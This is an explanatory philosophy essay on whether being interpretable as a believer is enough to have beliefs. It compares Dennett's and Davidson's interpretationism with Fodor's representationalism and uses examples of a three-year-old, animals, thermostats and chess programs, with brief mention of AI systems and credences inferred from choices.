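# Is being interpretable as a believer enough to have beliefs? Animals, children and AI systems

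## Attributing a belief, and two ways of having a concept

To believe something is to regard it as true (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, *Belief*, 2025). Beliefs include creeds and considered opinions, but also things people rarely think about, such as that they have a head or that there is a mug on the desk. People also attribute beliefs to animals and AI systems. When a dog barks at the foot of an oak, its owner may say that it thinks the cat is up there, and a chatbot user may say that the chatbot knows the capital of Spain. Such remarks often help people anticipate what the dog or the chatbot will do next, but philosophers disagree about what this success proves. Some hold that if the behaviour of a creature or system is best interpreted as that of a believer, that is enough to make it one. Others also require an internal state that has the content of the belief and helps to cause the behaviour.

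### An attitude and a content

Philosophers classify belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state that people report with a that-clause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* notes that the term is often credited to Bertrand Russell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form of such a report as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude and P is a sentence that expresses a proposition.

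Suppose that a girl of three announces at supper, "tomorrow is Tuesday", and that her mother tells a friend on the phone that her daughter believes tomorrow is Tuesday. The girl is the subject, believing is the attitude, and the proposition that tomorrow is Tuesday is the content. The two components vary independently. Her brother may hope that tomorrow is Tuesday and her grandfather may doubt it, which gives three attitudes to one content. Nor does the content belong to English: a German cousin who says "morgen ist Dienstag" that same evening expresses the same proposition. (The word "tomorrow" picks out a new day every evening, so the same sentence on Thursday would have a different content. That complication can wait.)

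The content of a belief seems to have parts. A girl who can think that tomorrow is Tuesday and that today is Monday can normally also think that today is Tuesday. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the idea that thinking happens in an inner language, called this feature of thought systematicity. He paired it with productivity, people's ability to think indefinitely many new thoughts. Both are easy to understand if thoughts have parts that can be recombined. Concepts are those parts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* treats their role as constituents of thoughts as relatively uncontroversial.

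Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. The concept of Tuesday might be a mental representation, something like a word in an inner language. It might be an ability, such as being able to tell Tuesdays from other days and to infer that Wednesday comes next. Or it might be what Gottlob Frege called a sense, an abstract way of thinking of the day that many minds can share. Most of what follows is compatible with any of the three.

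*A puzzle about concept possession* (2005) states an important principle that looks trivial. To have a propositional attitude, a thinker must possess the concepts included in its content. So if the mother's report is true, her three-year-old has the concept of Tuesday. Many people who would happily make the report would hesitate to say that the child has this concept.

### What attributions are for

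Belief attributions are useful partly because they help us predict behaviour. If the girl goes swimming on Tuesdays and loves it, a mother who thinks her daughter believes tomorrow is Tuesday will expect her to ask about the towel before bed. This prediction also depends on the girl's love of swimming, since a girl who had the same belief but hated swimming might hide the towel. Bennett (1991) argues more generally that neither belief nor desire helps to explain behaviour except in combination with the other, because an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants.

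We can also run the same reasoning backwards to explain what we observe. There is a towel on the bedroom floor because she thinks tomorrow is Tuesday and she wants to swim.

People also use belief attributions to hold one another to account. If tomorrow is Wednesday, the girl who believes it is Tuesday has made a mistake, and her mother can correct her, whereas merely wishing that tomorrow were Tuesday would not be a mistake. More is expected of adults. A tenant who believes that tomorrow is Tuesday and that the rent is due on Tuesday ought to conclude that the rent is due tomorrow, and her landlord may fairly complain if she does not. Nobody holds a three-year-old to that standard. The girl's mother corrects her without blaming her, which is some sign that "believes" does not imply all its usual demands when applied to a three-year-old.

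### Two readings of the mother's report

On one reading, the report is correct because it follows English speakers' usual practice for reporting each other's speech. The girl said the sentence, was not joking or reciting, and more or less speaks the language. Someone who meets these conditions counts as believing what she said, so her mother doesn't need to check anything else.

On the other reading, the report is correct only if the girl is in a state that represents Tuesday and guides what she expects and does. She will then look for the towel, protest when the car turns towards nursery instead of the pool, and say no when someone asks whether tomorrow is Sunday. If she just picked the word up from her brother a minute earlier, and would have said "Friday" just as readily, the report is false, even if it was natural to make.

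A harder case falls between these. The girl fetches her towel only because she thinks tomorrow is a swimming day, and she takes "Tuesday" to mean just that. If the pool moved her class to Thursday, she would call Thursday "Tuesday". She has an inner state about tomorrow that causes her behaviour, but it does not have the content in her mother's report, since Tuesdays and swimming days are different even when they coincide. So a rich inner life is not enough for the second reading, which also requires the state's content to match the report.

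Three is a realistic age for the example, because children say these words well before they use them as adults do. Maheshwari and Barner (2026) review earlier work in which children produced "tomorrow" at two or three but, by some estimates, did not understand it as adults do until seven or eight. Between those ages, results depend a good deal on the test. In their own study, North American three-year-olds who had played with different toys on two consecutive days understood "yesterday" and "tomorrow" when the words applied to that game, but did worse when the events came from a story. In a similar experiment in and around Delhi, reported in *Twice Upon a Time* (Maheshwari and Barner, 2025), three-year-olds did no better than chance on "tomorrow", though only 21 children of that age took part, across three language groups.

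"Tuesday" is probably the harder word. In *Today, Tomorrow, and Overmorrow*, 13% of English-speaking three-year-olds could recite the days of the week on the first try without help, compared with 92% of seven-year-olds. But reciting the days is a poor measure of understanding them, since a child may be able to do either without the other. According to *The Time Knowledge Questionnaire for children*, children first represent the days as a list, and a child can recite a list with little idea of what a week is.

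### Nominal and psychological possession

The two readings of the report correspond to two ways of having the concept of Tuesday. The philosopher George Bealer named the less demanding one in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession* (1998). On his definition, a subject possesses a concept "at least nominally" if and only if she has natural propositional attitudes (beliefs, desires and so on) toward propositions that have the concept in their content. The word "natural" excludes contrived relations that would have no place in any psychology.

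This includes people who get a concept partly wrong, such as Tyler Burge's patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, when arthritis is a disease of the joints. It also includes people with gaps in their grasp of a concept, such as someone who does not know whether a contract has to be in writing. Finally, it includes subjects who have the attitudes merely because interpreters attribute them. Bealer's examples are animals, children and members of other cultures. He observes that we credit them with beliefs involving concepts that matter to us without committing ourselves to any causally effective state with the attributed content. A psychology based on methodological solipsism, which classifies mental states only by what is inside the individual, would need such a state. Even without one, our practice would be to call the attributions correct.

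Bealer stays neutral about this practice-based view. He designs his theory to be compatible with it without depending on it, and he tells readers who doubt that the weak sense exists to treat his definition as a stipulation. He can therefore be cited for the distinction, but not for the claim that "believes" ordinarily expresses the weak sense.

From here on, this report uses *nominal possession* more narrowly than Bealer does. A person has a concept nominally when they have it only in the sense that others, correctly by their own practice, use its word to report what that person believes. The girl who echoes her brother has the concept of Tuesday nominally, if she has it at all. *Psychological possession* (a label of convenience, not Bealer's term) is having a concept through an inner state that helps to cause and explain one's behaviour. The girl who fetches the towel because she represents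 tomorrow as Tuesday has the concept in this way.

Bealer himself contrasts nominal possession with "full" or "determinate" possession, which he equates with understanding the concept. Full possession is a much stricter standard, which rules out error, gaps and reliance on other people's attributions. Very roughly, he holds that someone who fully understands a concept would have intuitions that track the truth about it, if her intelligence, memory and attention were good enough and she had the other concepts she needed. A girl might represent tomorrow as Tuesday and act on it sensibly, yet find nothing wrong with a week that had two Tuesdays. She would possess the concept psychologically but understand it incompletely.

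Other philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. *A puzzle about concept possession* distinguishes an undemanding sense of "possesses the concept" from a stronger one that is better expressed as "knows what Fs are". The trivial-looking principle needs only the undemanding sense. In these terms, the three-year-old may have the concept of Tuesday without knowing what Tuesdays are. Christopher Peacocke separates the conditions for possessing a concept from the conditions for attributing it. Neither distinction exactly matches the one between nominal and psychological possession, and an argument that works for one of the three may fail for another.

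### Appropriate, true, explanatory

The phone call helps to distinguish what makes an attribution appropriate, what makes it true and what makes it explanatory, which are easy to confuse.

The mother's report is appropriate if she has good grounds for it and it suits the purposes of the conversation. A clear answer from her daughter gives her good grounds. If the girl had been teasing without her mother knowing, the mother would still have had good grounds, but her report would have been false. A report can also be true but inappropriate, as when a stranger with no evidence correctly guesses that the child believes tomorrow is Tuesday.

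A belief report can also be true without explaining what someone does. Suppose our practice of attributing beliefs is enough to make the mother's report true, so that the girl counts as believing tomorrow is Tuesday because she sincerely said so. Then, at least on the face of it, the belief can hardly explain why she said so, because the explanation would be circular. The belief might explain other things she does, but only if her saying the sentence is part of a wider pattern in her behaviour, and whether it is remains a further fact about her.

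Daniel Dennett gives an opposing example. A chess player may find it useful to say that a computer program thinks it is good to get its queen out early, although the programmers know that nothing in the program represents that rule. The attribution predicts the program's play well, but it may not be true. Dennett uses the case to argue that a belief doesn't need a matching inner representation. He adds that most people believe zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild, though they have never considered it. Anyone who calls the chess attribution false needs to explain why it works.

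"Explanatory" can also be understood in two ways. On the dominant view, which owes most to Donald Davidson, explaining an action by a belief and a desire means citing its causes. An older tradition, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe, held that such explanations make sense of an action, or justify it, without naming a cause. So two people can agree that the girl's belief explains why she fetched the towel but disagree about whether anything inside her caused her to fetch it.

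### Belief without consciousness

The girl can also have a belief without being conscious of it, or conscious at all. She still believes that tomorrow is Tuesday after she falls asleep on Monday night. Philosophers call such a belief standing or dispositional, and call it occurrent while it is active, for instance when she has it in mind. Some attitudes may never become conscious. If speaking a language requires knowledge of its grammar, which is controversial, then speakers have many beliefs that they could not state.

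Most of the main positions on belief do not require even a potential for consciousness, so finding that an animal or machine has beliefs would not, by itself, settle whether it feels anything. John Searle, by contrast, holds that mental states must be at least potentially conscious, and Declan Smithies identifies believing with feeling conviction or being disposed to feel it.

### The main positions

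Representationalists hold that the girl believes tomorrow is Tuesday if she has an inner representation with that content and uses it in the way characteristic of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this view. Dispositionalists think it is enough that she is disposed to act, reason and react as if tomorrow were Tuesday, whatever inner workings produce the disposition. Functionalists identify the belief by its typical causes and effects, which is compatible with either view. Normativists add a condition that most of the others could accept: a state is a belief only if it is defective when it is false, unjustified or incoherent with her other attitudes.

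Eliminativists deny that anyone believes anything, because they expect a mature science of the mind to discard belief along with the rest of a mistaken folk theory. Instrumentalists and fictionalists keep talking about beliefs because doing so is useful, but hold that beliefs are real only in a thin sense or not at all. Ascriptivists hold that the girl's belief consists in the attributions people make, or would make, under shared standards. Interpretationists, most prominently Dennett and Davidson, hold that to have the belief is to be a system whose behaviour is best interpreted as that of something with the belief. Dennett calls interpreting a system in this way, as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, taking the intentional stance.

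## The view that being interpretable as a believer is enough

Dennett (1971) introduced the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a chess computer, whose next move an opponent might predict in three ways. She could take the physical stance and work out what will happen from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation, so people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns (the computer will print nothing because it isn't plugged in). She could take the design stance, ignoring the hardware and following the program on the assumption that every part works as designed. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way. Or she could take the intentional stance, work out the best move for something that wants to win,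 follows the rules and has information about the board, and expect the computer to make that move.

The intentional stance requires the least knowledge of the machine, but its predictions are the riskiest. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks, and an intentional-stance prediction also fails if every part works but the programmers designed the machine badly.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, states the method in general terms. We decide to treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. In an example from his earlier paper, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. We credit it with beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and with wanting to eat and to avoid the cat, so we predict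 that it will go for the cheese.

According to Dennett, a creature ought to believe the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it, so those are the beliefs we should attribute to it. The mouse believes that there is a cat on the left, but has no belief about how many whiskers the cat has. For desires, we start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and add whatever the creature thinks will help it get them. We assume that the creature is perfectly rational until we have to assume less. If the mouse runs straight at the cat, we first suspect that it didn't see the cat, and only later that something is wrong with the mouse.

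This rule only lets us attribute true beliefs, so each false belief needs its own explanation. Dennett thinks we will explain false beliefs mostly by pointing to true ones. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool also believes, correctly, that he seems to see one and that he is sitting a yard from the stool.

Speech complicates the attribution of beliefs because, Dennett argues, people often have to express their beliefs in words more precise than the beliefs themselves. A customer who orders baked beans has no particular number in mind and would object if the waiter asked how many, but people stating their beliefs often have to supply that kind of extra detail. The three-year-old who says "tomorrow is Tuesday" may be doing this, if her expectations about the next day are vaguer than the only sentence she has for them.

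### Why success might be enough

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He did not claim that the chess computer really has beliefs, and he added that we would make the same predictions if we called what we attributed "Intentional whatnots". By 1981 he held the stronger view that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity by attributing beliefs and desires to it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

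Dennett defends the objectivity of these attributions mainly by answering an objection from Robert Nozick. The objection imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a human body by physics alone. People are as simple to them as thermostats are to an engineer, so they never need to mention beliefs. If we count as believers only for observers who can't do the physics, whether we have beliefs seems to depend on who is observing us.

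Dennett responds by imagining a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and hear her ask whether the caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner, and could pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after a huge calculation that includes details the Earthling knew nothing about, such as how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a crash. If the Martian did not think in terms of beliefs and desires, the Earthling's success would look like magic to him. He would also fail to see which details were unimportant. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares by telephone, the Martian can predict the exact motions of the broker's fingers, but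 he would not see that countless other motions would have had the same effect on the market.

This is a good argument that facts about belief do not depend on whether anyone is interpreting the believer. Someone who took the intentional stance towards Mrs Gardner's caller could predict what he will do, even if nobody actually takes it. Dennett later developed this idea in his paper "Real Patterns". But the argument gives less support to the claim that having beliefs involves nothing more than being predictable in this way. A philosopher who thinks that beliefs are inner causes can agree that there is a real pattern in the caller's behaviour and add that the caller's beliefs produce it.

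Dennett expects some version of the language-of-thought hypothesis to prove correct for human brains. But he regards it as a further empirical claim about how the brain produces the pattern of behaviour, and he thinks we can doubt it without doubting that people have beliefs. In the 1971 paper he predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The prediction depends on their being competent and wanting to answer correctly, and it would hold equally well for Martian mathematicians with quite different insides. So its success isn't evidence of how their brains do the calculation. Dennett concludes that intentional explanations are empty as psychology, because they take for granted the rationality that psychology has to explain.

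### Solving for belief and meaning together

The intentional stance works on mice, which have no language, but Davidson was interested in speakers. A speaker's words give an interpreter more evidence, but she also has to work out what they mean. Suppose an interpreter who knows no German hears a man say "Es regnet". She could tell what he believed if she knew what the sentence meant, or make a good guess at its meaning if she knew what he believed, but at the start she knows neither. Davidson called her task radical interpretation, which means interpreting a speaker without a dictionary, a translator or prior knowledge of the speaker's mind.

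The interpreter can begin with an attitude she can detect before she understands the speaker's words. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that she may know that he holds a sentence true without knowing which truth he takes it to express. She notices that he holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him and not when it is dry. If she assumes that he is usually right about the weather, the sentence probably means that it is raining. In making this assumption, she applies the principle of charity, which lets her treat his beliefs as fixed while she works out what his sentences mean. Once she has interpreted enough of them, she can find where he is mistaken.

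The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* lists two principles of charity. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter expects the speaker's beliefs to fit together logically. Under the principle of correspondence, she expects him to be responding to the same features of the world that she would in his place.

Charity can change what an interpreter takes a word to mean. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) imagines that a ketch sails past and a friend watching with him admires the "yawl" (both are two-masted boats, with the smaller mast in different places). If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more plausible that he uses the word differently and has a true belief about what he sees than that he has misidentified the boat.

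The same reasoning applies to the girl who takes "Tuesday" to mean swimming day. A charitable interpreter who knew how she used the word would credit her with a true belief about swimming days and reject her mother's report. The interpreter would also reject the report about the girl who merely echoed her brother, because a belief about Tuesday would predict nothing else that this girl does. So interpretationists need not accept every attribution that people find natural.

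Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Davidson's view that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes. This is easier to accept for meaning. People learn languages by watching and listening to others, so it would be strange if the meaning of a word were hidden from every possible observer. Beliefs don't have to be shared in this way, and people keep many of them to themselves. Even so, Davidson's interpreter is well placed to discover them, since full information would include what the speaker would say and do in circumstances that never arise. Davidson also concluded that creatures without language have no beliefs, but Dennett's method does not imply this.

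### The thesis as a biconditional

Despite this difference, we can state the view that Dennett and Davidson share in one line:

> S believes that p if and only if the best overall interpretation of S's behaviour assigns S the belief that p.

"Overall" matters because a belief predicts behaviour only in combination with desires and other beliefs, so an interpreter can't test beliefs one at a time. It is harder to say what makes an interpretation "best". For Dennett, the best interpretation is the most predictive one, while Davidson puts more weight on finding the speaker rational and mostly right. These standards can conflict, for example when a roulette player doubles his stake on black after a run of reds. The most predictive interpretation may be that he thinks black has become more likely, which is a fallacy, but an interpreter determined to find him rational would look for some other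 reason.

A biconditional also leaves open whether one side explains the other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report a distinction that William Child drew in 1994 between constitutive and non-constitutive interpretationism. On the constitutive version, having a belief consists in being suitably interpretable as having it. On the non-constitutive version, the two merely go together, as the height of a mercury column goes with the temperature. A philosopher who thinks that beliefs are inner causes could accept the non-constitutive version, as long as only creatures with the right inner causes turned out to be interpretable. Either version would let us use interpretation to decide whether a dog has beliefs, but only the constitutive version is an account of what having a belief is.

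### Interpretable or interpreted

The biconditional does not require an actual interpreter. A hermit whom nobody has seen for thirty years may still believe that winter is coming, because an interpreter who watched him would interpret him best by attributing that belief to him.

Ascriptivists tie belief more closely to what people say, or would say, under shared standards. If custom in a village forbids crediting dogs with thoughts, an ascriptivist who goes by the village's standards would say that the dogs there believe nothing, but an interpretationist would say that the villagers are overlooking a pattern in the dogs' behaviour, as the Martians overlooked one in the stockbroker's. The two labels overlap in practice. Bruno Mölder's *Mind Ascribed* (2010), for example, has the subtitle "An elaboration and defence of interpretivism".

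The difference affects how well each view can answer the familiar objection that interpreters need beliefs of their own. To attribute a belief to her daughter, the mother must herself believe something about her daughter. If the mother's belief depended on someone else's attribution, that person would also need beliefs, and so on without end. This objection looks decisive against the crudest ascriptivism, on which a belief exists only if somebody actually attributes it, because nobody could have made the first attribution. Two people attributing beliefs to each other wouldn't solve the problem, since each would need the other to have beliefs first.

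Interpretationists can stop the regress because their view only requires that an interpretation would succeed if someone tried it. A lock can be pickable even if nobody ever picks it. Dennett says that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective". An ascriptivist can give the same reply by appealing to the attributions people would make, and not just to those they do make.

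A less damaging circularity remains. To interpret someone is to assign beliefs to them, so nobody who lacked the concept of belief could learn it from the biconditional. Dennett doesn't think any intelligent being could lack it, since even his Martians must view themselves as having beliefs and desires if they theorise, predict and communicate. An interpretationist might try to avoid the circle by treating an interpretation as an abstract pairing of behaviour with sentences, ranked by a formula that mentions no interpreter. But the ranking would have to reflect what it is rational to believe in a given situation, and it's hard to see how to state that without the concept of belief. So interpretationism is more plausible as an account of how belief relates to behaviour than as a definition of belief in simpler terms.

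### Thermostats

If I treat a thermostat as believing that the room is too cold and wanting it to be warmer, I can predict that it will switch on the boiler, and I will nearly always be right. Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), concludes that, on Dennett's view, any object is an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. Dennett's own examples include clams, apple trees and lightning.

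Dennett has a reason to deny that the lectern in front of him has beliefs, which is that treating it as a believer tells us nothing new. We already know that it won't move, so if we say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we are inventing the belief and the desire to fit. This reason doesn't exclude the thermostat, because a person who knows nothing about its wiring can learn something by treating it as a believer.

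Child distinguishes pure interpretationists, who hold that being interpretable as having a belief is sufficient for having it, from supplemented interpretationists, who hold that it is sufficient only when some background condition is also met. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, discussing a thermometer, take Dennett to require that attributing beliefs explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermostat would fail this test, because an engineer can understand it completely from the design stance, as an artefact.

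People might fail this test too. If "better" means better for a particular observer, the Martians have no need to attribute beliefs to us, so whether we have beliefs again depends on who is observing us. If it means that no description of the system's design could capture the same pattern, nobody yet knows whether people pass. Interpretationists could instead require a suitable inner organisation, which would exclude things like Ned Block's imaginary machine that finds all its replies in a vast look-up table. But that would give up much of what made interpretationism distinctive.

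In "True Believers", Dennett prefers to count the thermostat as a believer and show how little it believes. We say that it believes the room is too cold, but the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to different equipment, so nothing in it concerns heat in particular. At most, we can attribute to it a belief that something is too much one way or the other.

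Suppose we improve the thermostat. We give it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that if it is in Winnipeg in December, it is probably somewhere cold. We also let it choose its fuel and find the cheapest reliable supplier. Each addition makes the mechanism more complicated and leaves fewer other jobs it could do unaltered. Eventually only one interpretation is practically available, and we say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room. Rich beliefs therefore require considerable internal complexity, even though Dennett's criterion mentions only behaviour. He finds no "magic moment" on the way from the simple thermostat to us.

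The reply is consistent, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defended a similar attitude. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) he wrote that belief and related concepts have meaning only in approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand a definition that works in every conceivable case. But the reply makes the word "believer" much less informative. If thermostats are believers, learning that a dog is one tells us very little, and we need to ask how rich and specific its beliefs are.

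### Reading beliefs from choices

Belief also comes in degrees, though the attributions so far have been all or nothing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, Sophia is at least twice as confident that Vienna is the capital of Austria as she is that it will be sunny there tomorrow. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and usually measure it on a scale from 0 to 1.

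Decision theory offers a precise way to infer credences from behaviour, and Davidson modelled his own theory on it. He observes that a choice usually reflects both how much the agent values the possible outcomes and how likely she thinks they are. The interpreter sees only the choice and so, once again, has to infer two unknowns from it.

Suppose Ana has a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't, and she is indifferent between keeping it and swapping it for 70p. We assume that she ranks options by expected utility, that the utility of money is proportional to the amount, and that money is worth as much to her in wet weather as in dry. Let *c* be her credence that it will rain. The ticket is worth *c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × 0 = *c*, and the cash is worth 0.70. Since she is indifferent, *c* = 0.7.

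If we change the assumptions, the same choice yields a different credence. Suppose the utility of an amount of money is its square root, so that each extra penny matters less than the one before. Then the cash is worth √0.70, and Ana's credence is about 0.84. Or suppose utility is again proportional to money, but money is worth twice as much to her when it rains because she will want a taxi. Then the ticket is worth 2*c* and the cash is worth 0.7 × (1 + *c*), so her credence is about 0.54.

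More evidence about her choices can rule out some of these possibilities. Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" showed how to calibrate utilities first. If Ana doesn't care in itself how a coin lands, and is indifferent about which side wins her the prize, her credence in each side must be one half. The sum she would accept in place of an even chance of £1 or nothing then has half the utility of £1. If that sum is 50p, her utility for money looks proportional to the amount, and if it is 25p, the square-root rule fits better. *Ramsey's representation theorem* (Bradley 2004) argues that Ramsey's result solves the problem of measuring partial belief, and is in many ways still the best solution. Ramsey's method helps much less with the taxi, since the value of money to Ana might vary with the event we are asking about.

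Leonard Savage later proved a more general representation theorem. If a person's preferences are coherent enough, she acts as if she were maximising expected utility relative to some probability function. Bryan Wilder, who applies these ideas to language models, says we can call this probability function the agent's belief. Many interpretationists would welcome this, because the theorem does not describe what is going on inside her.

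### When the best interpretation is not unique

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. We can see how by giving Ana a different belief function. Wherever the first interpretation assigns her a credence *c*, the new one assigns her 0.1 + 0.9*c*:

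| | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| It will rain | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| It will not rain | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| It will either rain or not | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rule for valuing an option | Weight each payoff by the credence | Subtract 0.1 from the degree of belief, then weight the payoff by the result |

On the second interpretation, Ana's degrees of belief in rain and no rain add up to 1.10, which no probability function allows. But her choices are the same. The ticket is worth 0.63 × 1 = 0.63, and the 70p is worth 0.63 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.70 = 0.63, so she is still indifferent. The second rule always gives an option nine tenths of its expected utility, so it ranks every set of options in the same order as expected utility does, and we could not distinguish the two interpretations by observing more of Ana's choices.

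One might reply that this is only a change of scale, like measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* asks whether such alternatives are different psychological models or notational variants of one model. If they are notational variants, this is only a small problem for the interpretationist. On both interpretations, Ana is more confident of rain than of no rain, and we can treat that comparison as the real fact and 0.7 as a convenient way of recording it.

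If they are different models, the problem is more serious. The biconditional refers to "the best overall interpretation", but Ana's behaviour doesn't single one out. Zynda thinks that defenders of the probabilistic representation must treat talk of degrees of belief as non-realist or purely qualitative, or else find other reasons to favour that representation, such as its simplicity. The interpretationist can say that the first interpretation is simpler, but she must then explain why being simpler for us should make it true of Ana. Someone who thinks that credences are inner states could say that the correct interpretation depends on which quantities Ana's brain uses.

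Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, are more sceptical than Zynda. They argue that attempts to characterise degrees of belief through representation theorems are either inaccurate or uninteresting. Their argument counts against using decision theory to make interpretationism precise, but it counts less against Dennett and Davidson, whose interpreters can use much more than betting behaviour.

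Interpreters may also disagree because they start from different standards. Wilder notes that we can rationalise any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. For example, Ana might be certain that it will rain but dislike winning bets. To set such explanations aside, we need a view about what it is reasonable to believe and want, and two cultures might hold different views. Dennett accepts that they could then attribute different beliefs to the same person. He insists only that how well each set of attributions predicts her behaviour is an objective matter, and he allows that two sets might do about equally well. He expects such ties to be rare in practice with human beings. Following McCarthy, he compares this to the way a longer coded message is less likely to have two systematically unrelated decipherings.

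The analogy is reassuring about unrelated interpretations, but Ana's two belief functions are systematically related, so both would still fit her behaviour however much of it we observed. A cautious interpretationist could therefore amend the biconditional to say that S believes that p if and only if every best interpretation assigns S that belief. On this version, where the best interpretations differ, there is no fact about which is right.

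Dennett says much the same about people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. A man might assure everyone that his business is sound but quietly move his savings out of it. We could say that he believes what he tells people and moves the money out of habitual caution, or that he knows the business is failing and can't bring himself to admit it. If the two accounts predict his behaviour equally well, then on Dennett's view there is no fact about which belief he has. A stronger realist would reply that he has one or the other, and that the evidence we have used doesn't reveal which.

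## The view that belief needs an inner state that causes behaviour

If the businessman's behaviour doesn't settle which of the two beliefs he has, a realist who insists that he has one of them must say what does. Representationalists answer that which belief he has depends on what is stored in his head and how he uses it. In Fodor's version, to believe that p is to stand in a certain computational relation to an inner symbol that means that p, and thinking is a causal process that operates on such symbols. Fodor (1980) worked out some consequences of this view in "Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology", which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*.

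On this view, mental states can differ in their symbols or in how the thinker uses them. If a girl believes that tomorrow is Tuesday, her brother hopes it is and her grandfather doubts it, all three have symbols with the same meaning but use them differently. Philosophers often picture these uses as boxes. To believe that tomorrow is Tuesday is to have a sentence with that meaning in one's "belief box", and to want it to be Tuesday is to have one in one's "desire box". A sentence is in the belief box if it has the causes and effects typical of a belief, wherever it is in the brain.

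The sentences need not be in English. Fodor thought they belong to a "language of thought", which the brain stores in some neural code, so nobody expects a surgeon to see them. Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, compares them to sentences recorded on a cassette tape, which we can't read by looking at the tape.

### How shapes can do the work of reasons

Suppose the girl's belief box contains "tomorrow is Tuesday" and "if tomorrow is Tuesday, I swim tomorrow". Whenever the box contains both P and a sentence of the form "if P, Q", a mechanism in her brain adds Q. So it adds "I swim tomorrow". This belief, together with her desire to have a towel when she swims, causes her to fetch the towel.

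To apply the rule, the mechanism only has to detect that one string of symbols matches part of another, not that the string is about Tuesday. But the rule is valid whatever P and Q mean, so if the first two sentences are true, the new one will be too. The theory's main attraction is that it shows how a physical process that responds only to the shapes of symbols could still lead from one thought to another in ways that make sense given what the thoughts mean.

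### Why an accurate record would not be enough

For a representationalist, inner sentences must affect a person's thought or behaviour, as well as match what the person believes. Stich imagines a tiny screen inside his head that displays a sentence for each of his beliefs. When an elephant comes into view, the screen adds a sentence about it, and removes the sentence when the elephant leaves. But if a surgeon could take out the screen without changing Stich's behaviour or stream of thought, we would call the sentences a by-product of his beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. If his reasoning instead depended on a device that reads the screen, so that covering the words "Sven is an Italian" stopped him from concluding that Sven loves pasta, we would have much better reason to count the sentences as his beliefs.

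For the same reason, representationalists think a belief explanation is true only if it identifies an inner cause. When the mother says that her daughter fetched the towel because she thinks tomorrow is Tuesday, they take her to be naming a cause. On their view, if nothing in the girl that means that tomorrow is Tuesday helped cause her to go upstairs, the explanation is false, however well it helped her mother predict what she would do.

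Defenders of this view can also explain why a false attribution might predict well. The chess program that seems to think it should get its queen out early contains many other instructions, which together bring the queen out early. Those instructions are the true explanation, and the attribution is a convenient summary of their effect.

Dennett would reply that the pattern in the program's play is enough to make the attribution true. But the girl's trip upstairs is part of the pattern in her behaviour, so citing the pattern describes the sort of thing she does without explaining what made her do it. This objection assumes that belief explanations are meant to name causes, which some philosophers deny.

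Dennett's example of our belief that zebras don't wear overcoats is more awkward for the theory, since hardly anybody has a stored sentence about this. Representationalists usually say that we believe such things in a derivative sense, because we would infer them at once from sentences we do have stored. This seems a reasonable concession, since a belief that someone has never drawn on hasn't caused any of her behaviour, and so no explanation of her behaviour depends on its being stored.

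### Methodological solipsism

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) used "methodological solipsism" for the assumption that no genuine psychological state presupposes the existence of any individual except the person who is in it. He found this assumption in Descartes and in nearly all traditional philosophy of mind. Ordinary jealousy does not fit it, because if Othello is jealous of Cassio, then Cassio exists. A solipsistic psychology would have to replace jealousy with a state that Othello could be in even if he had imagined Cassio. Putnam called states that meet this restriction narrow and the others wide. He thought the restriction was useful only if narrow states mostly interact with one another, so that we could state psychological laws about them alone, and he doubted this.

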